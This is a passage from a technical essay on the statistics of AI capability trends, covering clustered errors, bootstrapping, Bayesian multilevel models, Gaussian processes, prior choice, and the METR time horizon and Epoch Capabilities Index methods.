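where s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If questions in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are positive and the standard error grows. Take 12 tasks in four families of three, where a model passes everything in two families and fails everything in the other two. Treated as independent, the 12 results give a standard error of 14 percentage points. The clustered formula gives 25 points, exactly what four independent results would give.

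This method suits a single average score from a benchmark with many groups. The analyst still has to decide what the groups are. Anthropic, where Miller works, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, such as the passage of text that the questions refer to. The right unit is less obvious for hand-made tasks. METR appears to label each of the five RE-Bench tasks as a separate family. But Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 in all four tasks where there was room to improve, going from 0% to 100% on one and from 25% to 100% on another. Barry suspects that this reflects a general strength in optimisation problems. If so, the five tasks belong in one family, and an interval based on METR's families is too narrow.

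A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so the formula for an average does not apply directly. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the collection of a new dataset by resampling the old one at three levels:

1. Draw as many families as the suite contains, at random and with replacement. Some families appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
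3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Recompute the family weights, refit the success curve and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. METR runs this separately for each model, which is fine for an interval around one horizon. For an interval around a slope, the analyst should give every model the same resampled families and refit all the horizons and the trend line each time, so that errors the models share cancel out. Resampling tasks doesn't show how different the slope might have been if other models had come out, so the analyst also needs to account for which models were released.

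The family weights change the estimate itself by limiting the influence of large families. For estimating an average, the best weight for each task in a family of m tasks is proportional to 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between tasks in the family. METR's weight of 1/√m matches this if ρ = 1/(1 + √m), which is 0.33 for a family of four, 0.25 for nine and 0.18 for twenty. METR's choice therefore implies moderate correlation that is weaker in larger families. The choice makes little difference, as Barry found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

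Leave-one-family-out validation, which Barry used to compare success curves, is for choosing between models, not for calculating an interval. Leaving out whole groups is also useful for testing models of trends over time. If an analyst removes one release at a time, a close relative of the missing release usually remains in the data and makes the prediction too easy. Removing all of one company's releases, or all those from the last six months, is a harder and more realistic test.

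### Small evaluations

Clustered standard errors still rely on a normal approximation, which treats the error in an average as bell-shaped. For a pass rate p from n independent tasks, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). If a model passes 18 of 20 tasks, this interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it passes all 20, the interval has zero width. Bootstrapping doesn't fix this, because every resample of 20 passes contains 20 passes. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 84% to 99.9% for the same result.

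In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true pass rates, then measured coverage, the share of evaluations in which an interval contains the true pass rate. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also inaccurate. A simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula for pass rates, were accurate.

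Bowyer and colleagues tested methods on grouped questions, giving each group its own pass rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. In small evaluations, intervals based on clustered standard errors did not have correct coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with the same grouped structure gave correct coverage.

The Bayesian model had an advantage in this test because the simulated pass rates came from its own prior, which guarantees that its intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated data from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior. Coverage was generally still at least as good as with the normal approximation, which is stronger evidence for the method. Their advice is compatible with Miller's. The normal approximation works for thousands of questions in many groups, while a few dozen questions need a Wilson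 interval if they are independent and a grouped Bayesian model if they are not.

### Multilevel models and partial pooling

A multilevel model estimates all groups together and assumes that their true values are scattered around a common mean. Groups with little data borrow from the others, which is called partial pooling. If the groups have standard deviation τ around an overall mean μ, and a group's n independent results have variance σ² each, its estimate is

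w × (group average) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Suppose the overall pass rate is 50%, τ is 15 percentage points and σ² is 0.25. A family with 4 passes in 4 attempts has w = 0.26, so its estimate is 63% instead of 100%. A family with 80 passes in 100 attempts has w = 0.9, so its estimate is 77% instead of 80%. Estimates for families with few attempts therefore shrink towards the mean much more than estimates for families with many.

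Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations. They claim it gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. In one example, they test whether more reasoning effort raises the success rate on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. They ran OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini with different amounts of reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 without reasoning. Because high reasoning effort is expensive, they made only about ten attempts per task and model.

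As in METR's data, most tasks had a success rate of 0 or 1. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, in which each combination of task and setting has its own success probability θ:

log-odds of p = model + difficulty + γ × effort + task

θ ~ Beta(κp, κ(1 − p))

Here p is the expected success rate, γ is the effect of effort and κ determines how much θ varies around p. The correlation between attempts is 1/(1 + κ), which connects the model to the design effect. With κ = 1, ten attempts count as 1.8 independent ones, and with κ = 10, the average under the paper's prior, they count as 5.5. The model estimates κ from the data together with the other parameters. It also assumes that the task terms come from a common distribution, so one task with ten successes out of ten does not get an extreme estimate.

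The beta-binomial model predicted the data better than two binomial models, one with effort and one without, according to WAIC, which estimates accuracy on new data. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on easy and medium tasks, but had no clear effect for o1 on hard ones. These estimates of γ are better evidence for the value of effort than the beta-binomial model's advantage over the binomial model without effort, because those two models also treat repeated attempts differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 each ran at only one level of effort, so their intervals around zero mostly reflect a prior centred there.

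GAIA is a good example of pooling but a weak test of the claim about small data. Each task had ten attempts, but there were 11,650 observations in total, and the effects of effort are estimated from thousands of them. With less data, the prior on τ determines how strongly the groups pool. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding (1,257 responses) and 84% on reasoning (6,768 responses), a gap of 1.8 log-odds. The prior for the spread between domains had a scale of 0.1, but there was enough data to outweigh it. With 20 responses per domain and a spread of 0.1, each domain's own results would get about 5% of the weight, and the estimates for coding and reasoning would be nearly identical.

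Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent when the narrower of their credible intervals lies inside the wider one. That rule is risky with sparse data, because a model with three results has an interval so wide that it will contain the intervals of many other models, including some models that are much better or worse. It is safer to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the two models or, as Bowyer and colleagues propose, the probability that one is better than the other.

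The HiBayES examples contain no release dates, but adding them is straightforward:

ability of a release = a + b × date + company effect + release effect

The slope b is the trend, and the company effect allows for a developer whose models are consistently above or below it. Nguyen and Fithian's item response model already has terms for task families and individual tasks. A model like this is the natural choice when an analyst wants one interval that allows for several kinds of grouping. Its weak point is the company effect, because the data barely determine how much companies differ when only three or four are at the frontier.

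### Modelling dependence over time

Company effects assume that all releases from a company are equally correlated, whether they are two months or two years apart. Time-series models let the correlation fade as the gap between releases grows. Autoregressive errors do this while also assuming that releases eventually return to the long-run trend line. If release dates are irregular, the correlation between two errors can be modelled as φ^t, where t is the time between the releases (in months, for instance) and φ is the correlation when t = 1.

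A random walk drops the return to the line. Each release starts from the level of the previous one:

x_i = x_(i−1) + drift + random step

A random walk is the better description if one company's new training method raises the level and every later model keeps the gain, while autoregressive errors are better if the method only brings forward progress that would have come anyway. With 11 releases, we can hardly distinguish φ = 0.9 from a random walk, so the choice between the two is mostly an assumption.

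The interval for the doubling time depends heavily on whether deviations from the trend are independent or accumulate from one release to the next, as in a random walk. Under a random walk measured without error, the best estimate of the drift uses only the first and last points, because the steps between them add up to the same total. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 7.5 doublings and 35 months apart, which gives a central estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. If 11 evenly spaced releases over that period scattered independently around a line with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the 95% interval would run from 4.3 to 5.0 months. If 0.3 were instead the standard deviation of each random step, the interval would run from 3.7 to 6.2 months.

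A sensible analyst would fit both versions and report the wider interval unless there was good reason to expect a return to the trend line. METR fits neither version, because its ordinary regression treats the errors of successive releases as independent.

### Gaussian processes over time and tasks

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves or surfaces. It makes the values at any set of points jointly normal, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between any two points. For evaluations, the kernel can depend on both time and task similarity:

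k = s² × exp(−(t − t′)²/(2ℓ²)) × r

Here t and t′ are two release dates, ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades, s² is the variance and r is the similarity of the two tests, from 0 to 1. If s² = 1, ℓ = 12 months and r = 0.5, two results from different tests a year apart have a covariance of 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.30. If one noisy result (noise variance 0.25) is 1 unit above expectation, the estimate for the same test on the same date rises by 0.8, and the estimate for the other test a year later rises by 0.24.

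Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, so the long-run trend should be a separate straight line, with the process describing departures from it. This approach is useful when results are irregularly spaced in time and tests overlap only partly in content. It needs a defensible measure of similarity, and a dozen releases are too few to determine the length scale ℓ.

Researchers have used Gaussian processes on AI systems for some years, but mostly not to estimate trends across releases. *Exploiting a Zoo of Checkpoints for Unseen Tasks* (Huang, Qiu and Church, 2021) treated the space of tasks as a Gaussian process to find existing models that would transfer to new tasks. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (2022) included a version that learns the similarity between tasks from the results, to predict performance for pairs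 of languages. Two later works include time, but only time within training. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) links the learning curves of related models through a shared average curve, and *Predictable Scaling* (2026) takes its kernel from 9 or 13 earlier training curves.

The closest application to evaluation results is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate a model's average score from a small selection of questions. For an established benchmark, the kernel comes from earlier models' scores, so two questions have a high covariance if the same models tend to do well on both. The method then picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the average. Huang and colleagues report that it needs 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods to get within one percentage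 point of the true score.

An important limitation for capability trends is that the method assumes the old models and the new one come from the same distribution, whereas the trend exists because new models are better. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by using only earlier models with similar profiles, but the method gives no estimate if there are fewer than three. A frontier model with new abilities is the most likely to have no similar predecessors. The number of earlier models also limits the kernel, because scores from N models can reveal at most N − 1 independent patterns of covariance, however many questions there are.

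### Neighbouring places and spatial confounding

Disease mapping has long dealt with sparse results from many places. A district with two cases of a rare disease gives a poor estimate of its own rate, so statisticians assume that adjacent districts are alike. In the most common neighbourhood prior, the conditional autoregressive prior, the effect of place i, given its neighbours, is normal with

mean = average of the neighbours' effects, variance = τ²/(number of neighbours)

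For example, suppose a country's test results give an estimated effect of 1.0 with variance 0.2, and its three neighbours have effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With τ² = 0.3, the prior for the country has mean 0.4 and variance 0.1. The prior is twice as precise as the country's own data, so the combined estimate is 0.6. Analysts usually add a second, unstructured effect so that a place can differ sharply from its neighbours. A random walk applies the same idea to dates, treating the previous and next dates as neighbours.

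An institute that gives a safety test in thirty languages could use a neighbourhood prior, treating languages in the same family as neighbours. These priors are still used mainly in spatial statistics, and METR, HiBayES and *ProEval* do not use them. Neighbourhood priors suit a fixed set of places with clear neighbours. A Gaussian process is easier to justify if distance matters more than adjacency, and a multilevel model is enough if the places merely form groups.

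All these smooth terms can absorb a real trend when the date and the place change together, a problem known as spatial confounding. Suppose an institute tests the latest models in ten countries over two years, starting in the north and moving south, and scores rise by 10 points. Either the models improved or the test is easier in the southern languages, and these results can't separate the two explanations. If the prior standard deviation is 5 points for the trend and 10 for the north-south difference, the posterior divides the rise in proportion to the variances, 25 to 100, giving 2 points to the trend and 8 to the spatial term. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the trend would get 8.

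With a flat prior on the trend, the estimated trend is the full 10 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −10 to 30 because the spatial difference remains unknown. Some analysts force the spatial term to be uncorrelated with the date. This also gives an estimate of 10 points, with a much narrower interval, but only by assuming that place contributed nothing to the rise. Leaving out the spatial term makes the same assumption.

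Confounding can also occur in data that aren't spatial. Older models have scores on GSM8K and newer ones on FrontierMath, so a term for groups of similar benchmarks could absorb some of the progress between 2023 and 2025. Only the scores on OTIS Mock AIME, which connect the two periods, limit how much it can absorb.

Fitting the trend with and without the smooth term will show the problem, but fixing it requires different data. If the institute tests an old and a new model in the same country, any fixed difference between countries cancels out of the comparison. A few such pairs would do more to separate the trend over time from differences between countries than a more elaborate kernel would. The institute has to run these tests before the developer withdraws the older model.

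## Choosing priors and checking what they imply

Every Bayesian trend estimate requires choosing priors, such as the two prior standard deviations in the ten-country example. Before fitting a model, an analyst can work out what trends a prior implies and reject the prior if those trends are absurd.

### What different priors assume

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon's growth rate r was about 2.57 doublings per year, or one doubling every 4.7 months. If deviations accumulate as a random walk with steps of 0.3 doublings, the standard error of r is about 0.33.

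With a flat prior, the estimate stays at 2.57. A flat prior protects the analyst from the charge of choosing the answer, but it doesn't help when results are few. Suppose a new benchmark has results for only two releases, three months apart, and each horizon has a standard error of one doubling. The standard error of r is then 5.7. If the estimate is 3, the 95% interval runs from −8 to 14, which ranges from a collapse to a 16,000-fold increase in a year.

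A weakly informative prior makes extreme values improbable and gives plausible values nearly equal probability. A normal prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 changes the first estimate only from 2.57 to 2.54. In the two-release example, the same prior narrows the interval to between −0.8 and 4.9, which is almost the same as the prior's own interval. Whether a prior is weak therefore depends on how much data there is.

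An informative prior can come from an earlier trend. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about 1.7 doublings a year. With a prior centred on 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated growth rate for the later period falls from 2.57 to 2.10 doublings a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 4.7 to 5.7 months. This adjustment is sensible if progress continued at its old pace, but if progress sped up, the new estimate understates the acceleration. With a wider prior, whose standard deviation is 1, the doubling time is 4.8 months. GPT-4 is an endpoint of both periods, so an error in its horizon makes one growth rate too high and the other too low.

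Hierarchical priors, such as those used in partial pooling, let the analyst estimate how much benchmarks or companies differ instead of deciding it in advance. With only a few groups, though, that estimate depends mostly on the prior for the size of those differences.

Structural priors impose a relationship, such as an order. They are useful when the order is beyond dispute but the data are too sparse to show it. However, requiring an order also affects the expected gaps between values. If two abilities have independent standard normal priors and the analyst requires the second to be at least as high as the first, the expected gap between them is 1.13 standard deviations before any data are seen. With five releases in a required order, the expected gap between the first and the last is 2.33 standard deviations, so the prior implies an upward trend whose size nobody specified.

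### A prior that is flat on one scale only

Suppose an analyst believes the doubling time T is somewhere between 2 and 24 months and makes every value equally likely. Since r = 12/T, this range corresponds to 0.5 to 6 doublings a year. Doubling times from 12 to 24 months take up more than half of the range of T, but they correspond to growth rates between 0.5 and 1, a small part of the range of r. The probability density of r is

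p(r) = (1/22) × 12/r²

which is 144 times as high at r = 0.5 as at r = 6. The analyst has chosen a prior that strongly favours slow growth.

The table shows how four priors distribute probability over the same range. The growth factor, 2^r, is the number by which the horizon multiplies in a year.

| Prior is flat in | Doubling time under 4 months | 4 to 12 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
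| Doubling time | 9% | 36% | 55% |
| Doublings per year | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Growth factor per year | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 28% | 44% | 28% |

With a standard error of 0.33, the choice between the first two priors hardly matters. A prior flat in doubling time moves the most probable r from 2.57 to about 2.49. If the standard error were twice as large, that prior would move it to about 2.2, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months instead of 4.7.

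Only a prior flat in the logarithm has the same shape whether it is put on the doubling time or the growth rate. But it excludes zero growth, for which the doubling time is infinite. If a plateau is possible, it is better to put the prior on the growth rate r, which is also the slope the regression estimates.

### Simulating trends from the prior alone

Few people can tell from a formula whether a prior is reasonable, but they can judge the trends it implies. In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates the trends those values would produce, and checks whether they look plausible, all without using the data.

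To check a prior on yearly growth in the time horizon, we can simulate three years of growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes. Each simulation draws r, the number of doublings per year, from the prior and multiplies the horizon by 2^(3r). The table shows three normal priors. Its last column counts simulated horizons under one second or over 80,000 hours, roughly a working lifetime.

| Prior for r | Median horizon after three years | Middle 90% of horizons | Under a second or over a working lifetime |
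|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, SD 10 | 4 minutes | under a trillionth of a second to over 5 billion years | 65% |
| Mean 0, SD 2 | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds to 62 hours | 9% |
| Mean 2, SD 1.5 | 4.3 hours | 1.5 minutes to 720 hours | 0.2% |

The first prior should be rejected because about two thirds of its trends are absurd, even though its width might make it look cautious. The second has more reasonable extremes, but half of its trends fall, which is impossible for a measure of the best ability reached so far. The third prior is usable, although the horizon still falls in 9% of its simulations. An analyst could prevent this by allowing only positive values of r, but with sparse data that restriction would produce an estimate of some growth even if the true trend were a plateau.

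An analyst has to judge which trends are absurd using evidence from outside the results to be fitted. If the analyst rejects a prior because it disagrees with METR's horizons for 2023 to 2026, and then fits those same horizons, the data count twice and the interval comes out too narrow. The analyst also shouldn't reject trends that are only surprising. In 2023, someone who knew the earlier rate of 1.7 doublings a year might have ruled out anything above 2, including the growth that followed.

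A fuller check would also simulate the scatter between releases and the passes and fails on each task. Priors that each seem reasonable can imply absurd results when combined. Suppose a prior adds half a doubling for every release, regardless of its date. In a year, a company with two releases then gains one doubling, while a company with twelve small updates gains six, a 64-fold increase.

### When several answers fit equally well

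Some parameters are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine their values. In the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, σ(α(C − D)), adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, which sets the scale's zero point and unit without changing the expected scores.

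The problem is more serious if each AI model has several abilities. Suppose a benchmark's score depends on 2 × maths + 1 × coding, and a model has a maths ability of 3 and a coding ability of 4, so its total is 10. We could instead describe the model by its maths ability, 3, and its coding lead over maths, 1. With weights of 3 and 1, the total is still 10. The same conversion works for every benchmark and every model, so we can't tell from the scores which description is right.

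The two descriptions can give different trends. If maths and coding both rise by 1 in a year, the first description shows progress on both axes, while the second shows progress in maths and no change in the coding lead. So a trend on a single axis means little until we use something other than the scores to fix the axes.

### A four-axis index and its structural priors

A Bayesian version of the ECI from September 2026 ran into this problem. Its developers wanted to put people and AI models on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both orders, so the developers gave every test-taker four abilities:

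expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights (which must be positive), d is the difficulty, and g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. After fitting, the developers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks done with tools), and older question-answering tests.

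Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores for estimating four abilities. Without structural priors, repeated runs of the fitting program produced two different sets of axes.

The developers first added an order for the nine human tiers, which range from average people to committees of experts. A domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee must be at least as good as one of its members. The human data could hardly have established this order, because the twelve benchmarks with scores for average people and the thirteen with scores for domain experts do not overlap. Adding the order removed most of the warnings from the sampler, the program that explores the posterior, but the axes still differed between runs.

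The second, softer structural prior makes each release in a series, such as the Claude Opus models, likely to be better than the one before. The expected gain grows with the time between releases, so that a company doesn't get higher estimates just for releasing many small updates. The prior ties versions of a model with different reasoning effort to the same release but doesn't order them, because more effort sometimes makes results worse. With both priors, all the runs agreed on one set of axes.

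To compare the fits, the developers estimated how well each one would predict a score left out of the data. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities each fit assigned to the left-out scores, so a higher total is better. The last column gives the difference between each fit's total and the final fit's, with its standard error.

| Fit | Sets of axes found | Sampler warnings | Held-out prediction compared with the final fit |
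|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | 0 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Four axes, no structural priors | 2 | 778 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, human order only | 2 | 80 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four axes, both priors (final) | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Three axes, both priors | 2 | 12 | −191 ± 14 |

Most of the improvement over the one-axis index came from adding axes. The human order did not improve prediction, so the gain of about 107 came from linking the releases. Three axes were worse than four and again produced two solutions, so the agreement in the final fit also depends on the number of axes.

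The final fit still has a problem, because four of its ten runs reached a second solution with the same axes but different positions for the human tiers and for 18 older or small AI models. The second solution fits the scores equally well, but it puts the human tiers an average of 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence.

Six of the ten runs ended in one solution and four in the other. In the first solution, the best AI models were reaching the skilled generalist tier on the agentic axis in late summer 2026 and would pass a committee of domain experts by mid-2027. In the second, they were about to pass every human tier. The first solution also places the best models above average people on fluid intelligence, while the second places them below. The six-to-four split doesn't make the first solution 60% probable, because the number of runs that end in a solution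 depends on where the runs start as well as on how probable the solution is. A forecast should show both solutions.

The required order of the human groups also affects the forecasts. In the first solution, AI models reach the domain experts' level of fluid intelligence by spring 2027. But the domain experts have no scores on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define this axis. Their position comes from the required order and from indirect evidence on other benchmarks, so we should have little confidence in that date.

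### Whether an improvement prior can create a trend

A prior that new releases are probably better than their predecessors seems to assume the trend that the estimate is meant to measure. Ho and colleagues made no assumptions about how capabilities change over time or with training compute. The developers of the four-axis index answer that their prior has only a weak influence, and that a release can still rate below its predecessor if its scores are worse.

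This defence is stronger when the release has more scores. Suppose the prior for the gain over a year has a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 0.5, and we know the earlier release's ability exactly. The new release's scores indicate no gain. If they measure its ability with a standard error of 0.25, the estimated gain is 0.2, and the data have mostly overridden the prior. With a standard error of 0.5 the estimated gain is 0.5, and with a standard error of 1 it is 0.8. For a release with no scores, the estimate is the prior mean of 1.

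The prior can create a trend where data are thin. The developers introduced the prior because recent models sometimes have too few scores, and those models are at the end of the trend line, where they strongly affect the slope and any forecast. To reduce this risk, the developers forecast only from models whose ability has a posterior standard deviation below 0.33. But they make an exception for selected frontier releases, and a small posterior standard deviation can come from the prior rather than the data.

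The forecasts also follow the highest ability reached so far in each posterior draw. This record can never fall, and it tends to select models whose ability that draw overestimates. If ability estimates are more uncertain for recent models than for older ones, the record will rise too fast even without an improvement prior.

The choice of axes is a harder problem for the defence. In the maths and coding example, an improvement prior on every axis favours the description in which both axes rise, and the scores can't correct for this because both descriptions reproduce every score. The four-axis index leaves less freedom in the choice of axes, since its runs without structural priors found only two sets. Still, the improvement prior helped select the axes on which the developers then measured progress.

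Better held-out prediction doesn't confirm the assumption that releases improve on their predecessors. Linking a release to its predecessor helps predict a missing score even if the expected improvement is zero, because related models have similar abilities. The test also removes only one score at a time, so scores from the same model at other levels of effort often remain in the data. None of the fits in the comparison links releases without also assuming improvement. Adding one that does would show how much of the gain of 107 in held-out prediction comes from similarity alone. Fitting simulated data with no progress would show how much of a trend the prior can produce.

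A safer version for estimating a trend would infer the average gain from the data and allow it to be negative. Estimates for releases with few scores would still draw on scores from related releases, but the prior would no longer fix the direction of progress. The four-axis index would then need another way to determine its axes, such as running more of the existing benchmarks on the same models.

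### Epoch AI's Bayesian index

Epoch AI chose much weaker assumptions when it changed its own index. The index keeps a single axis and has no structural priors. Álvarez and Barry (2026) announced the change on 4 November in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, citing better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

The main priors, all on a raw scale before conversion to ECI points, are as follows.

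| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability and difficulty | Flat from −50 to 50 |
| Slope of a benchmark | Lognormal around 1, with a spread learned from the data |
| Prior for that spread | Lognormal around 0.5 |
| Noise of a benchmark | Lognormal, with a typical value and spread learned from the data |
| Prior for the typical noise | Lognormal around 0.1 |

The slope prior is an example of a hierarchical prior. With a spread of 0.5, 90% of benchmarks have slopes between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical slope. If benchmarks differ more than that, the data can increase the estimated spread.

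The flat priors for capability and difficulty would fail a prior predictive check. At the typical slope, the expected score is above 99% or below 1% whenever capability and difficulty differ by more than 4.6. Two numbers drawn from −50 to 50 differ by more than that about nine times in ten, so about nine in ten simulated scores would be close to 0% or 100%, unlike those in a real table of benchmark results.

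This does little harm as long as each model has informative scores. If M is a model's expected score on a benchmark, σ_b the benchmark's noise when the expected score is one half, and α its slope, one score determines capability with a standard error of roughly

2σ_b / (α√(M(1 − M)))

With σ_b = 0.1 and a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, Epoch AI's figure for ARC-AGI, an expected score of 50% gives a standard error of about 2 ECI points, and an expected score of 99% gives almost 10. On WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, the same noise would give a standard error of 5 points even at 50%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Without such a rule, the flat prior would barely limit the capability estimate for a model with nearly perfect scores on every benchmark.

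The intervals are also relative to two anchor models. Epoch AI rescales every posterior draw to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their fixed scores, so these two scores have no uncertainty. If the raw distance between them is 5% larger in one draw than in another, a model with the same raw lead over GPT-5 scores about 173 instead of 174. The rescaling multiplies every trend in a draw by the same factor, so it affects the stated speed of progress in points per year but not whether progress has accelerated.

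The clearest benefit of the new method is direct comparison between models. Epoch AI's table of frontier models from before the change gives o3 a score of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, and a reader can't tell from them how likely o3 is to be the better model. If the errors were normal and independent, the probability would be about 92%, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would be 97%. With a Bayesian fit, the analyst can account for the correlation by counting the draws in which o3 is ahead.

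Scores published before and after the 4 November change are difficult to compare. Even before the change, the index moved when new results came in. Epoch AI's list of Barry's publications, *Alexander Barry*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in mid-September, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166 on 23 October. A week after the change, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

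Before the change, the frontier was advancing by 14 points a year. Starting from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024, that rate leads to about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2's 174 therefore looks like a large jump, but part of the difference may come from the new method. Measuring the jump requires scores for Fable 5.2 and all the earlier models from the same Bayesian fit.

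## Finding out whether the estimate comes from the data or the prior

A prior that passes a predictive check can still determine most of the final estimate. For a single growth rate, a formula gives the share of the estimate that comes from the data. Larger models require diagnostics, each of which can miss a prior's influence.

### The weight on the data

Suppose the prior for the growth rate r is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the data give a measured slope b with standard error s. The posterior density of r is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

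exp(−(r − m)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(b − r)²/(2s²))

This product is also a normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

(r − m)/τ² = (b − r)/s²

and solving for r gives

posterior mean = w × b + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The posterior variance is (1 − w)τ², where w is the weight on the data and τ is the prior's standard deviation. If the standard error s equals τ, the data and the prior each get half the weight. The partial-pooling formula for task families is the same, with a family's average as the measurement. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the special case where the prior mean m is 0 and τ is 1, so the posterior mean is the measurement divided by 1 + s².

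### Five releases in a year

Suppose a hypothetical company releases five models at quarterly intervals over one year. Their time horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The variance of the fitted slope, s², is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average. Here s² = 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, so the standard error is 0.63 doublings a year.

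The analyst takes the prior from Kwa and colleagues, whose seven-month doubling time corresponds to 1.71 doublings a year, and chooses τ = 0.5. The five releases then show a slope of 3, a doubling time of four months. The weight on the data is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.4), or 0.38, and the posterior mean is

0.38 × 3 + 0.62 × 1.71 = 2.21

which is a doubling time of 5.4 months. The 95% interval runs from 1.44 to 2.98 doublings a year, so it excludes the measured value of 3. Someone who saw only "5.4 months, with an interval from 4.0 to 8.3" might think the results argued against a doubling time of four months, when four months is exactly what the releases showed. From the data alone, the interval would be 1.76 to 4.24 doublings a year, or 2.8 to 6.8 months.

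Suppose the errors of successive releases are correlated, so that the true s² is four times as large. The weight on the data falls to 0.14, and the posterior mean is 1.89, a doubling time of 6.4 months. The 95% interval is only about a fifth wider than before, even though s has doubled. The posterior can't be wider than the prior in this model, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the data are good.

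A longer record helps both by adding releases and by spreading them over more time. The table assumes that the company keeps its quarterly schedule and that the measured slope stays at 3.

| Releases | Period covered | Weight on the data, independent errors | Estimated doubling time | Weight on the data, s² four times as large | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 0.38 | 5.4 months | 0.14 | 6.4 months |
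| 9 | 2 years | 0.79 | 4.4 months | 0.48 | 5.1 months |
| 13 | 3 years | 0.92 | 4.1 months | 0.74 | 4.5 months |

The estimated doubling time falls from 5.4 to 4.4 months between the first two rows only because the data have gained weight relative to the prior. The company's measured rate of progress hasn't changed, but a reader who compares its reports from year to year could mistake the drop for an acceleration.

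### Forecasts that return to the prior

With a Gaussian process, the weight on the data differs from one date to another. Suppose the covariance between two dates is v × exp(−d/ℓ), where v is the prior variance, d is the time between them and ℓ is the length-scale. (This exponential kernel describes the same fading correlation as autoregressive errors.) If one result lies y above the prior mean and has noise variance n, the estimate at distance d from it lies above the prior mean by

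y × exp(−d/ℓ) × v/(v + n)

The last factor has the same form as w, with v in place of τ² and n in place of s². Suppose the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance, so that this factor is 0.8, and the result is 2 units above the mean.

| Distance from the result | Estimate above the prior mean | Standard deviation, as a share of the prior's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 45% |
| 1 length-scale | 0.59 | 94% |
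| 3 length-scales | 0.08 | 99.9% |

If the length-scale is six months and the newest model is two doublings above the long-run line, the forecast for 18 months later is almost on the line. Testing the newest model on more tasks would barely change the forecast, which would be only 0.10 doublings above the line even with no measurement noise.

The forecast returns to a measured trend if the analyst estimated the prior's trend line from a long series of releases, but to an assumption if the analyst fixed the line at a doubling time of seven months. A constant prior mean, a common default in software, is worse because it pulls the forecast back towards the average ability of all the models in the data. The forecast will then show future models losing ability, although no result shows a decline.

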